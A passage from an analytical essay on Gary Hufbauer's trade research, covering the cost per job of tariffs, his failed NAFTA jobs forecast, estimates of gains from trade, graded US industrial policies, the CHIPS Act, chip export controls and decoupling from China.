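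The Commission also found that the steel and aluminium tariffs reduced output in industries that use the metals by $3.5 billion in 2021, more than the $2.2 billion they added to metal production. The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank with union funding, disputes that the tariffs did these industries much harm. Its report *Why Global Steel Surpluses* argues that steel prices had little or no effect on the prices of cars, appliances and other goods that contain steel. Both findings can be right, since manufacturers may absorb higher steel costs or lose orders without raising their own prices.

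### What the cost per job leaves out

The measure counts protected firms' gains as part of the cost. Hufbauer reports those gains separately and argues that they weaken the case for protection, because politicians promise to help workers but most of the money goes to companies. In the first steel estimate, subtracting the firms' $2.4 billion gain leaves $3.2 billion, or about $370,000 per job. The Treasury probably collected some of that $3.2 billion as tariff revenue, which would make the net cost even lower.

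It also does not measure what happens to a town when its main employer closes. Hufbauer responds that governments should help displaced workers directly, which costs less than protecting their jobs. The cost comparison is persuasive, but the argument depends on governments providing the help. In 2008 he and Schott described American adjustment programmes as inadequate "to this day".

Cost per job is least useful for judging security aims. A country may want to make its own steel in case of war, and the measure cannot show whether that is worth the money. Hufbauer told Fox Business that the steel tariff was "not a jobs program", whatever politicians called it. That is a fair reply to claims about employment, but it doesn't address the security argument.

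### The NAFTA forecast

Hufbauer's predictions about jobs proved harder to defend. Before Congress voted on NAFTA in 1993, he and Schott forecast that the agreement would create 316,000 American jobs and displace 145,000, a net gain of 171,000 by 1995 compared with 1990. Supporters of NAFTA quoted the jobs figure, although Hufbauer wrote in *North American Free Trade Agreement*, a magazine article from the same year, that the agreement should be judged by gains in efficiency and growth rather than by the number of jobs. He estimated those gains at perhaps $15 billion a year for the three countries.

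Bruce Arnold, in *Estimating the Effects of NAFTA* (1993), a review for the Congressional Budget Office, explained how Hufbauer and Schott had reached an earlier forecast of 130,000 jobs. Most of the studies he reviewed used models of the whole economy. Hufbauer and Schott reasoned by analogy with 31 earlier episodes in which developing countries had opened their markets. They assumed that Mexican exports would grow at the average rate in those episodes and that foreigners would invest a net $12 billion a year in Mexico. The calculation then had four steps:

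1. By 1995 Mexico's yearly exports would be $10.3 billion higher and its imports $22.3 billion higher.
2. The United States would account for 75 per cent of each, buying $7.7 billion more from Mexico and selling it $16.7 billion more.
3. The US trade balance would therefore improve by $9 billion.
4. Each $1 billion of improvement would create 14,500 jobs, or about 130,000 in all.

Mexico's extra imports exceed its extra exports by $12 billion, the same amount as the assumed foreign investment. The American surplus therefore depends on foreigners continuing to invest in Mexico.

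Arnold saw an advantage in the analogy, because past episodes already include effects that are hard to model, such as faster productivity growth. But the method could not separate NAFTA's effects from those of Mexico's other reforms. His main objection was to the fourth step. In the long run, wages adjust until most people who want work can find it, so a trade surplus does not permanently raise employment. The United States, for example, had run large trade deficits at full employment in the mid-to-late 1980s.

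In *The Failed Case for NAFTA*, a 1993 paper for the Economic Policy Institute, Jeff Faux disputed Hufbauer and Schott's jobs forecast. He argued that most of the predicted jobs came from Mexican reforms that had already happened, and that by Hufbauer and Schott's own figures NAFTA itself would add only 23,000. He also thought the peso was overvalued and that the American trade surplus would disappear when it fell. Faux noted that Hufbauer expected a devaluation of 10 to 20 per cent after Mexico's 1994 election. A fall of even 10 per cent would cancel the advantage that American exporters gained from the end of Mexican tariffs.

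### The peso crisis and the argument over jobs

Mexico devalued the peso in December 1994, and within months it had lost about half its value against the dollar. Foreign investors withdrew their money, Mexicans could afford fewer imports, and Mexican goods became cheaper for Americans. Hufbauer and Schott had forecast a US trade surplus with Mexico of $7 billion to $9 billion by 1995, rising to $9 billion to $12 billion after 2000, in a passage McMillion reprinted in *Pro-Nafta Forecasts Have Failed Spectacularly* (2011). Instead, the United States went from a $1.7 billion surplus in 1993 to a $16.2 billion deficit in 1996, according to the Economic Policy Institute.

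In 1997 the Economic Policy Institute calculated that the United States had lost 420,208 jobs because of larger trade deficits with Mexico and Canada, 250,710 of them because of trade with Mexico. It rejected the peso crisis as an excuse. The estimate for Mexico comes to about 14,000 jobs per $1 billion change in the trade balance. Hufbauer and Schott had used almost the same ratio to predict a gain in jobs, but they had expected the trade balance to improve, and it worsened.

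Hufbauer and Schott returned to the agreement in *NAFTA Revisited* (2005), which compared NAFTA's first seven years with its supporters' aims and its critics' charges. They replied to the job-loss claims most directly in *NAFTA's Bad Rap* (2008), written after Barack Obama said during his presidential campaign that NAFTA had caused the loss of a million jobs, a figure from the Economic Policy Institute. Hufbauer and Schott called the institute's arithmetic "antiquated" and wrote that trade agreements probably have no net effect on the level of employment. Even 100,000 lost jobs a year would equal only 0.6 per cent of the 16.5 million jobs that people quit or lose annually.

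They called the million a gross figure that ignored the jobs exports support, but according to Public Citizen, a consumer group opposed to NAFTA, it already subtracted the jobs created from the jobs lost. Their more important point was that a trade balance cannot be converted into a lasting number of jobs, and they were right. Arnold had told them the same thing in 1993, and it undermines their own forecast as much as the Economic Policy Institute's estimate.

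Hufbauer and Schott also attributed more than two-thirds of the 2007 deficit with Canada and Mexico to energy imports. Excluding energy, the United States had a $4 billion surplus with Canada but a $47 billion deficit with Mexico. The peso crisis explains why the forecast failed so quickly, but neither the crisis nor oil explains why the surplus with Mexico never returned.

Hufbauer warned in 1993 that immigration from Mexico might rise for five to ten years because the country's population was young, and it did rise. He also thought that Mexican income per head might reach half the American level in three or four decades. But from 1995 to 2007 Mexico's economy grew by 3.7 per cent a year and the American economy by 3.1 per cent, a difference that he and Schott conceded was too small to narrow the income gap. They blamed Mexico's failure to reform its tax and energy systems, along with corruption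 and drug trafficking.

The 2008 article estimated NAFTA's effect on income rather than jobs. Its rough figure was a gain of $60 billion a year in American income, or about $200 per person. That is about 0.4 per cent of GDP, slightly above the zero to 0.3 per cent in most of the models Arnold had reviewed.

In *NAFTA at 20* (2014), Hufbauer, Cimino and Moran kept the same view of employment but conceded more about wages. They found that trade with Mexico had caused some job losses, though few compared with normal labour market turnover, and that NAFTA had contributed somewhat to lower manufacturing wages. They also credited NAFTA with turning Mexico into a major car producer and helping it become a multiparty democracy. They stated that nearly 2 million American jobs depend on trade with Mexico, a figure that counts existing jobs rather than jobs NAFTA created.

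A critic writing for Common Dreams (2014) objected to their treatment of Mexico's slow growth, noting that Venezuela had grown about twice as fast over the previous decade. The comparison is less convincing now because Venezuela's economy collapsed soon afterwards, but Mexico's growth remains the weakest part of the case for NAFTA.

### The payoff from trade since 1950

Hufbauer's largest estimates cover all of America's postwar trade growth. In 2005 he, Scott Bradford and Paul Grieco put the gain at about $1 trillion a year, or 10 per cent of GDP. *The Payoff from Globalization* (2005), written with Grieco, put this at about $10,000 per household. *The Payoff to America from Globalization* (2017), written with Lu, raised the total to $2.1 trillion and also reported 156,250 manufacturing jobs lost to trade in each of the previous 13 years. *America's payoff from engaging in world markets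 since 1950* (2023), written with Hogan, put the gain at almost $2.6 trillion in 2022, or $19,500 per household. It also noted that imports had caused more than 300,000 workers a year to lose or change jobs between 2001 and 2016.

Nobody can observe an American economy that stayed closed after 1950, so these studies combine several kinds of indirect evidence: comparisons of trade and income across countries, estimates of the value of a wider choice of products, measurements of how competition shifts output to more efficient firms, and simulations of a return to the high tariffs of the 1930s. The 2023 paper draws on more than a dozen earlier studies, according to Conversable Economist (2024).

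The total is probably too high. Countries trade more as they grow richer, so a link between trade and income does not prove that trade caused all the growth. The separate gains may also overlap. The total also includes the effects of container ships, air freight and better communications, so it greatly overstates what trade agreements alone achieved.

Hufbauer's own estimates also vary widely with the method. In 1994 he and Elliott put the net loss from all remaining American barriers at less than 0.2 per cent of GDP. In 2017 he and Lu wrote that further liberalisation could bring the country as much as $540 billion a year by 2025, roughly ten times the earlier figure as a share of GDP. The later estimate includes more kinds of gains, but the difference is so large that $2.6 trillion is a rough upper estimate at best.

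Hufbauer has continued to defend trade agreements. In *Have Trade Agreements Been Bad for America?* (2022), he, Alan Wolff and Robert Lawrence rejected the claim that the previous 40 years of agreements were a mistake, calling it a "false narrative". In 2023, he and Hogan argued that the government should keep trade open and give displaced workers a better safety net. The average gain of $19,500 per household does not show how much of the gain reached those workers.

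## Industrial policy, the CHIPS Act and technology controls on China

Industrial policy is government action, such as subsidies, tariffs or research funding, meant to build up chosen industries or firms. Hufbauer recalled in ProMarket that it was once so unfashionable that people jokingly called it "the policy that shall not be named". By 2021 both the Trump and Biden administrations had taken it up, and he and Jung reviewed the American record to see what results the new programmes could bring.

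### Fifty years of industrial policy, graded

In *Scoring 50 years of US industrial policy, 1970-2020*, Hufbauer and Jung examined 18 episodes, grouped by whether the government blocked imports or opened foreign markets, subsidised specific firms, or backed research and development. Steel and textile policies were meant to rescue declining industries, solar and wind policies to cut carbon emissions, and semiconductor policies to give the United States a lead in a new technology.

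For each episode they asked whether the industry became competitive, whether the policy saved or created jobs at a reasonable cost, and whether it advanced the technological frontier. They considered the cost reasonable if each job cost no more per year than the industry's average wage. They graded each answer from A+ to D. According to Conversable Economist's *Lessons from a Half Century of US Industrial Policies* (2021), they converted the grades to numbers for their summaries: 4.5 for an A+, 4 for an A, 3 for a B, 2 for a C and 1 for a D.

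Hufbauer and Jung gave steel a D on all three questions. The industry exported about 8 per cent of its output in 2019, much the same as in 1970, and depended on protection as heavily as ever. On jobs, they used the disputed estimate that the 2018 tariffs cost $900,000 per job, about 15 times the average steel wage of $59,000. The main technical advance was the minimill, which makes steel from scrap, and it did not result from protection. Nucor, the leading minimill company, supported free trade until its former chief executive died in 2002.

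The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, had the best record. The government gives DARPA's scientists and engineers broad guidance, and they award grants to promising but risky projects without political interference. If a project works, private firms turn it into products. Hufbauer and Jung also praised Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 programme for Covid-19 vaccines, because it backed several competing companies.

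The other episodes were more mixed. In about half of the 18 episodes, the cost per job saved or created was below the prevailing wage, though this doesn't count jobs probably lost in industries that buy the protected goods. In an interview for Institut Montaigne's *Making US Industrial Policy Effective*, Hufbauer and Jung placed state subsidies for car plants, electronics firms and film producers in the middle. Such subsidies seldom cost an extravagant amount per job, but they mostly move jobs from one state to another.

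Hufbauer and Jung concluded that import protection is seldom worthwhile and that opening foreign markets is a better use of trade policy. They made one big exception, for barriers, or threats of them, that lead a world-class foreign firm to build in the United States, as Toyota did in the 1980s and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC was doing. Public research funding had by far the best record, while choosing a single firm to advance a technology gave inconsistent results because it shut out rival solutions.

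The comparison somewhat favours DARPA, which counts as one case although it has funded a great many projects. Its successes can make up for its failures, while a subsidy to a single company depends on that company alone. This weakens the contrast in the grades more than it weakens Hufbauer and Jung's advice, part of which is to spread funding across projects.

The grades also don't reflect disagreements about what happened. One example, from outside the study's headline cases, is Sematech, a research consortium that American chipmakers formed with government money in the 1980s. Noahpinion's *Industrial policy starts with semiconductors* describes a general consensus that Sematech helped to develop new chips but did little for American firms' sales overseas. Economists found that its members spent less on their own research than other firms did. That could mean the subsidy replaced private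 spending, or that members saved money by sharing results.

A more basic objection is that a grade shows how an industry fared after a policy, not how it would have fared without one. Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2023), in *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, raise this objection to the older research in general, which they call largely correlational. They find that newer studies, which better isolate cause and effect, are more favorable to industrial policy. This is a good reason not to treat the 18 grades as measurements. But a policy can increase an industry's output and still cost more than it is worth, and Hufbauer and Jung at least tried to estimate the costs.

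The two sides partly agree. A Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) essay cites the 18 cases as evidence for scepticism but accepts that industrial policy sometimes works. *Computer Chips vs. Potato Chips* (2022), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, concedes that markets should guide most industries. ITIF wants explicit government support only for strategic industries, and semiconductors are the obvious candidate.

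### The CHIPS Act in prospect

Hufbauer first objected that the semiconductor plan was small. Before the CHIPS Act passed, he and Jung told Institut Montaigne that an earlier Senate bill offered about $50 billion for semiconductors and $200 billion for other technology. This might average $50 billion a year over five years or more, compared with the more than $600 billion that American companies and governments already spent on research. They thought the bill would not change the outcome of the technology race with China. They preferred larger research tax credits, including for foreign firms such as Samsung, more money for top universities and a warm welcome for foreign scientists.

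In the same interview, they listed artificial intelligence among the technologies Americans feared China would dominate. Hufbauer's connection to AI policy is through his work on chips and trade.

President Biden signed the CHIPS Act in August 2022. Estimates of its cost vary with what they include. The usual total of $280 billion covers the whole law, including its science programmes. Kim (2025), in *Chip Security*, counts $53 billion of federal investment in semiconductors. Hufbauer later used a figure approaching $200 billion, which adds the tax credits for building chip plants.

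Hufbauer and Hogan (2022), in *CHIPS Act will spur US production but not foreclose China*, expected the law to achieve many of its aims. It would lead to more American chip plants and faster research, while export controls and agreements with allies would keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines from China and Russia. But the law would make no real difference to chip supplies for two or three years, and slower economic growth had already ended the shortage that helped get it passed. They also expected China to respond by redoubling its efforts to make its own chips.

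They warned the United States against copying China and called American self-sufficiency in chips an illusion. The United States exported expensive chips and imported cheap ones, so meeting all its own needs would mean investing in basic chips while trying to beat China in advanced ones. They advised it to concentrate on advanced chips, where they thought it had a clear advantage.

The prediction about timing was right. In January 2025 the United States still made none of the world's advanced chips, according to ABC News' *Biden's big semiconductor law will ramp up US chip production*. But this also complicates the advice, because American companies lead in designing advanced chips while Taiwan makes most of them. A lead in design does not protect a company if war disrupts its supplier's factories.

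### Subsidies and trade law

In 2024 Hufbauer turned to the legal side of chip subsidies in *Semiconductor subsidies and WTO rules*, a short note for Columbia University. In 2009 he had written about the WTO's treatment of the American car industry's bailout, and in 2021 about the prospects for reforming subsidies.

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules forbid subsidies tied to exports or to the use of domestic goods. Other subsidies for particular industries are legal unless they harm another member's trade. Governments may also depart from trade rules in some circumstances to protect their essential security, and Kim notes that the United States justified the CHIPS Act as a national security law. Enforcement is weak because the WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since 2019.

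The economic problem with chip subsidies is that other governments respond. Kim attributes $450 billion of private investment to the CHIPS Act, but also Chinese retaliation and a $380 billion global subsidy race. If every major chip-producing country pays companies to build at home, the subsidies partly cancel out and taxpayers pay more for the same factories.

### The 2025 report

Hufbauer and Hogan (2025), in *Industrial policy through the CHIPS and Science Act*, assessed the programme against its goals. They confirmed their main prediction, that it would sharply increase American production of advanced chips, and agreed that this would improve national security by reducing the risk of shortages. But they now doubted that it was the best security for the money, and they expected it to reduce but not end American reliance on imported chips.

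They estimated that the act would create about 93,000 construction jobs and 43,000 permanent ones, and that each job would cost taxpayers about $185,000 a year. ABC News reports that this was twice the average salary of American semiconductor workers. The CHIPS Act therefore fails as a jobs programme on the test Hufbauer and Jung used in 2021, though by a much smaller margin than the steel tariffs.

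The yearly cost per job depends on how long the jobs last. If the total subsidy is $200 billion, a cost of $185,000 a year implies about 1.1 million years of work. The permanent jobs alone would take 25 years to provide that much, or fewer if construction jobs are included. The yearly cost would be higher if plants closed early or hired fewer people than expected.

Congress wanted the United States to make 20 per cent of the world's advanced chips by 2030. Hufbauer and Hogan answered "Maybe" when asked whether it could. The country would need more subsidies, skilled workers and electricity. South Korea and Taiwan were also giving their chipmakers generous tax credits to stay ahead.

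They also criticised Congress for not considering alternatives, such as a chip stockpile run by the Federal Emergency Management Agency, or payments to chip users and foreign producers to keep larger inventories in the United States. The criticism is fair, because lawmakers who justify a law on security grounds should compare the cost of different ways to provide that security. But a stockpile is best suited to a short disruption. Advanced chips go out of date quickly, and no realistic reserve could replace Taiwan's factories for several years.

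Defenders of the act put more weight on that danger. AEI's *Does the CHIPS and Science Act Argue for Industrial Policy?* treats protection from broken supply chains as a benefit that the old debate about markets and subsidies left out. AEI, a conservative think tank that has usually favoured open markets, calls the act "unambiguously successful" in raising private investment, but also sees drawbacks. American Compass's *Chipping Away* defends the act by comparing it with the 2017 tax cuts, which it says failed to deliver the investment their designers had promised.

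The investment figures look less impressive once the tax credits are included. Kim's $450 billion in investment is more than eight times the $53 billion in direct federal money, but only a little over twice Hufbauer and Hogan's $200 billion, which counts the tax credits. Some of the plants might also have been built without government help.

### Evidence on jobs

Later research supports the claim that the act created jobs. Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen (2025) studied employment in the counties most likely to benefit. With one method, they found about 110 extra semiconductor jobs per affected county. With another, which focused on counties with fabrication plants, they found about 180, an increase of 11.8 per cent, according to NBER's *Job Growth in Counties Targeted by the CHIPS and Science Act*. The gains began after the Senate passed the earlier bill in 2021, before companies had received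 any money.

Nationally, Erten and colleagues estimated about 15,000 to 16,000 jobs in the core industry, roughly a third of the permanent jobs that Hufbauer and Hogan expected. Many plants had not opened yet, so the two figures do not conflict. The study also found more construction work, but NBER reports no evidence of higher semiconductor wages, more jobs at suppliers or higher county GDP.

Arizona is a useful check because it has some of the largest new plants. *Where the CHIPS Fall*, a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, found substantial job gains in Maricopa County, although existing chip facilities there cut staff as new ones hired. The gains were small relative to the federal money committed, and each additional job will probably continue to cost more than under ordinary stimulus spending. This supports Hufbauer and Hogan's position on cost, while the work of Erten and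 colleagues supports the defenders' claim that the act had an effect.

### From subsidies to shares and tariffs

The programme that Hufbauer and Hogan assessed had changed considerably by late 2026. In August 2025 Trump announced that the government would take a 10 per cent stake in Intel, paid for with CHIPS Act subsidies it had already promised. AEI's *Where Are the CHIPS Going to Fall?* (2025) notes that this made the government Intel's largest shareholder, and argues that the original grants had at least preserved competition between companies. The stake goes against Hufbauer and Jung's advice on single firms, because the government now has a financial reason to favour one chipmaker over its rivals.

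Rickard describes a broad American shift in 2025 from subsidies to tariffs, which reached their highest rates in more than a century. In September 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said a broad semiconductor tariff was coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*.

Hufbauer and Hogan had rejected chip tariffs in their 2025 report. They saw "no compelling reason" to expect better results in America than in Europe, where tariffs had failed to revive chip production. ITIF's *Section 232 Semiconductor Tariffs Could Undermine US Economic Growth* (2026) estimates that a 25 per cent chip tariff would lower GDP per person by $170 in the first year and by nearly $5,000 by the tenth. ITIF opposes the tariffs even though it supports government help for the chip industry.

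The exemptions make the proposal harder to dismiss because they are meant to attract chipmakers. In 2021, Hufbauer and Jung cited TSMC as an exception, a firm that trade barriers had helped to attract. *Semiconductor Tariffs as Policy Whiplash* casts doubt on that example, arguing that tariffs alone may not explain TSMC's expansion in the United States because chipmakers also consider suppliers, regulation and technological trends.

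Michel (2026), in *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, calls the credit a subsidy for data centres and urges Congress to let it expire on schedule. Cytera (2026), in *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence*, describes a wider change, from subsidising chip factories to supporting all the computing technology that AI needs. Hufbauer and Hogan's estimates of cost and jobs remain useful for assessing the 2022 programme, but less so for its replacement.

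### Export controls

In October 2022 the United States banned exports to China of the most advanced chips, the equipment to make them and related expertise. In The Strategist, an Australian policy site, Hufbauer called these controls Washington's most serious attempt to undermine China's military. He and Hogan accepted that the controls would work in the short term. In their 2022 brief they wrote that these and other measures had already caused a sharp drop in the fortunes of Chinese technology firms.

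Hufbauer and Hogan were less confident about the long term. In another article that year, they judged that Chinese alternatives were decades away, but thought the delay might lead China to steal more intellectual property or nationalise foreign chip firms. They also feared that controls would spread to other industries and draw Biden into a second Cold War. Hufbauer thus sees controls much as he sees sanctions. Both can do heavy economic damage, but a determined rival will look for substitutes rather than give in.

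Supporters of the controls think they can succeed even if China does not give in. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called them a "new strategic asset" that could impose costs on adversaries and eventually weaken their forces. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), which compares them with Western controls during the Cold War, cites reports of equipment shortages, severe bottlenecks and low yields of usable chips in China. If the aim is delay, China's effort to replace American technology does not prove that the controls have failed. They should then be judged by how long the delay lasts and whether it is worth the lost sales and the risk of retaliation.

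Loopholes could also explain disappointing results. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accuse Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes that China can exploit, and want Congress to act. AEI goes further, arguing that blocking Chinese participation in the supply chains of vital products matters more than subsidies. Hufbauer accepts controls for security but wants them to be narrow. He told Wang (2023), in *APEC economies aspire to expand business with both China and US*, that the government should openly applaud American firms that trade with or invest in China outside national security areas.

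### Decoupling from China

Hufbauer opposes a general break with China because of the gains from trade. In *Learning from Brexit*, another note for Columbia, he compared decoupling in 2023 with Britain's departure from the European Union. In both cases, a country loosens ties with a major trading partner for political reasons. But Britain kept tariff-free trade in goods with the EU and did not regard it as a military threat, so Brexit is a better guide to the economic costs of separation than to its security benefits.

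Hogan and Hufbauer noted in *Despite disruptions, US-China trade is likely to grow* that trade between the two countries reached a record in 2022, even though sales of some products, including semiconductors and aircraft, had fallen. They concluded that calls for severe or total decoupling might be ill-advised.

In his interview with Wang in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, Hufbauer estimated that each additional $100 billion of trade between the United States and China raised GDP by $30 billion in each country. He forecast that this trade would grow to about $855 billion by 2025. If losing trade lowered GDP at the same rate, ending that much trade would cost each country about $257 billion a year, or nearly 1 per cent of American GDP. The actual cost would depend on which goods were no longer traded, since some are much harder to replace than others.

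An equal gain of $30 billion is proportionally larger for China than for the United States, because China's economy is smaller at market exchange rates. Someone who cares mainly about the balance of power could therefore accept all of Hufbauer's figures and still want less trade on security grounds.

His forecast depended on political relations staying roughly the same, and he warned in the same interview that security restrictions might expand substantially. Trade in goods between the two countries later fell far below its 2022 record, but much of the decline came from the steep tariffs of 2025 rather than from security restrictions.
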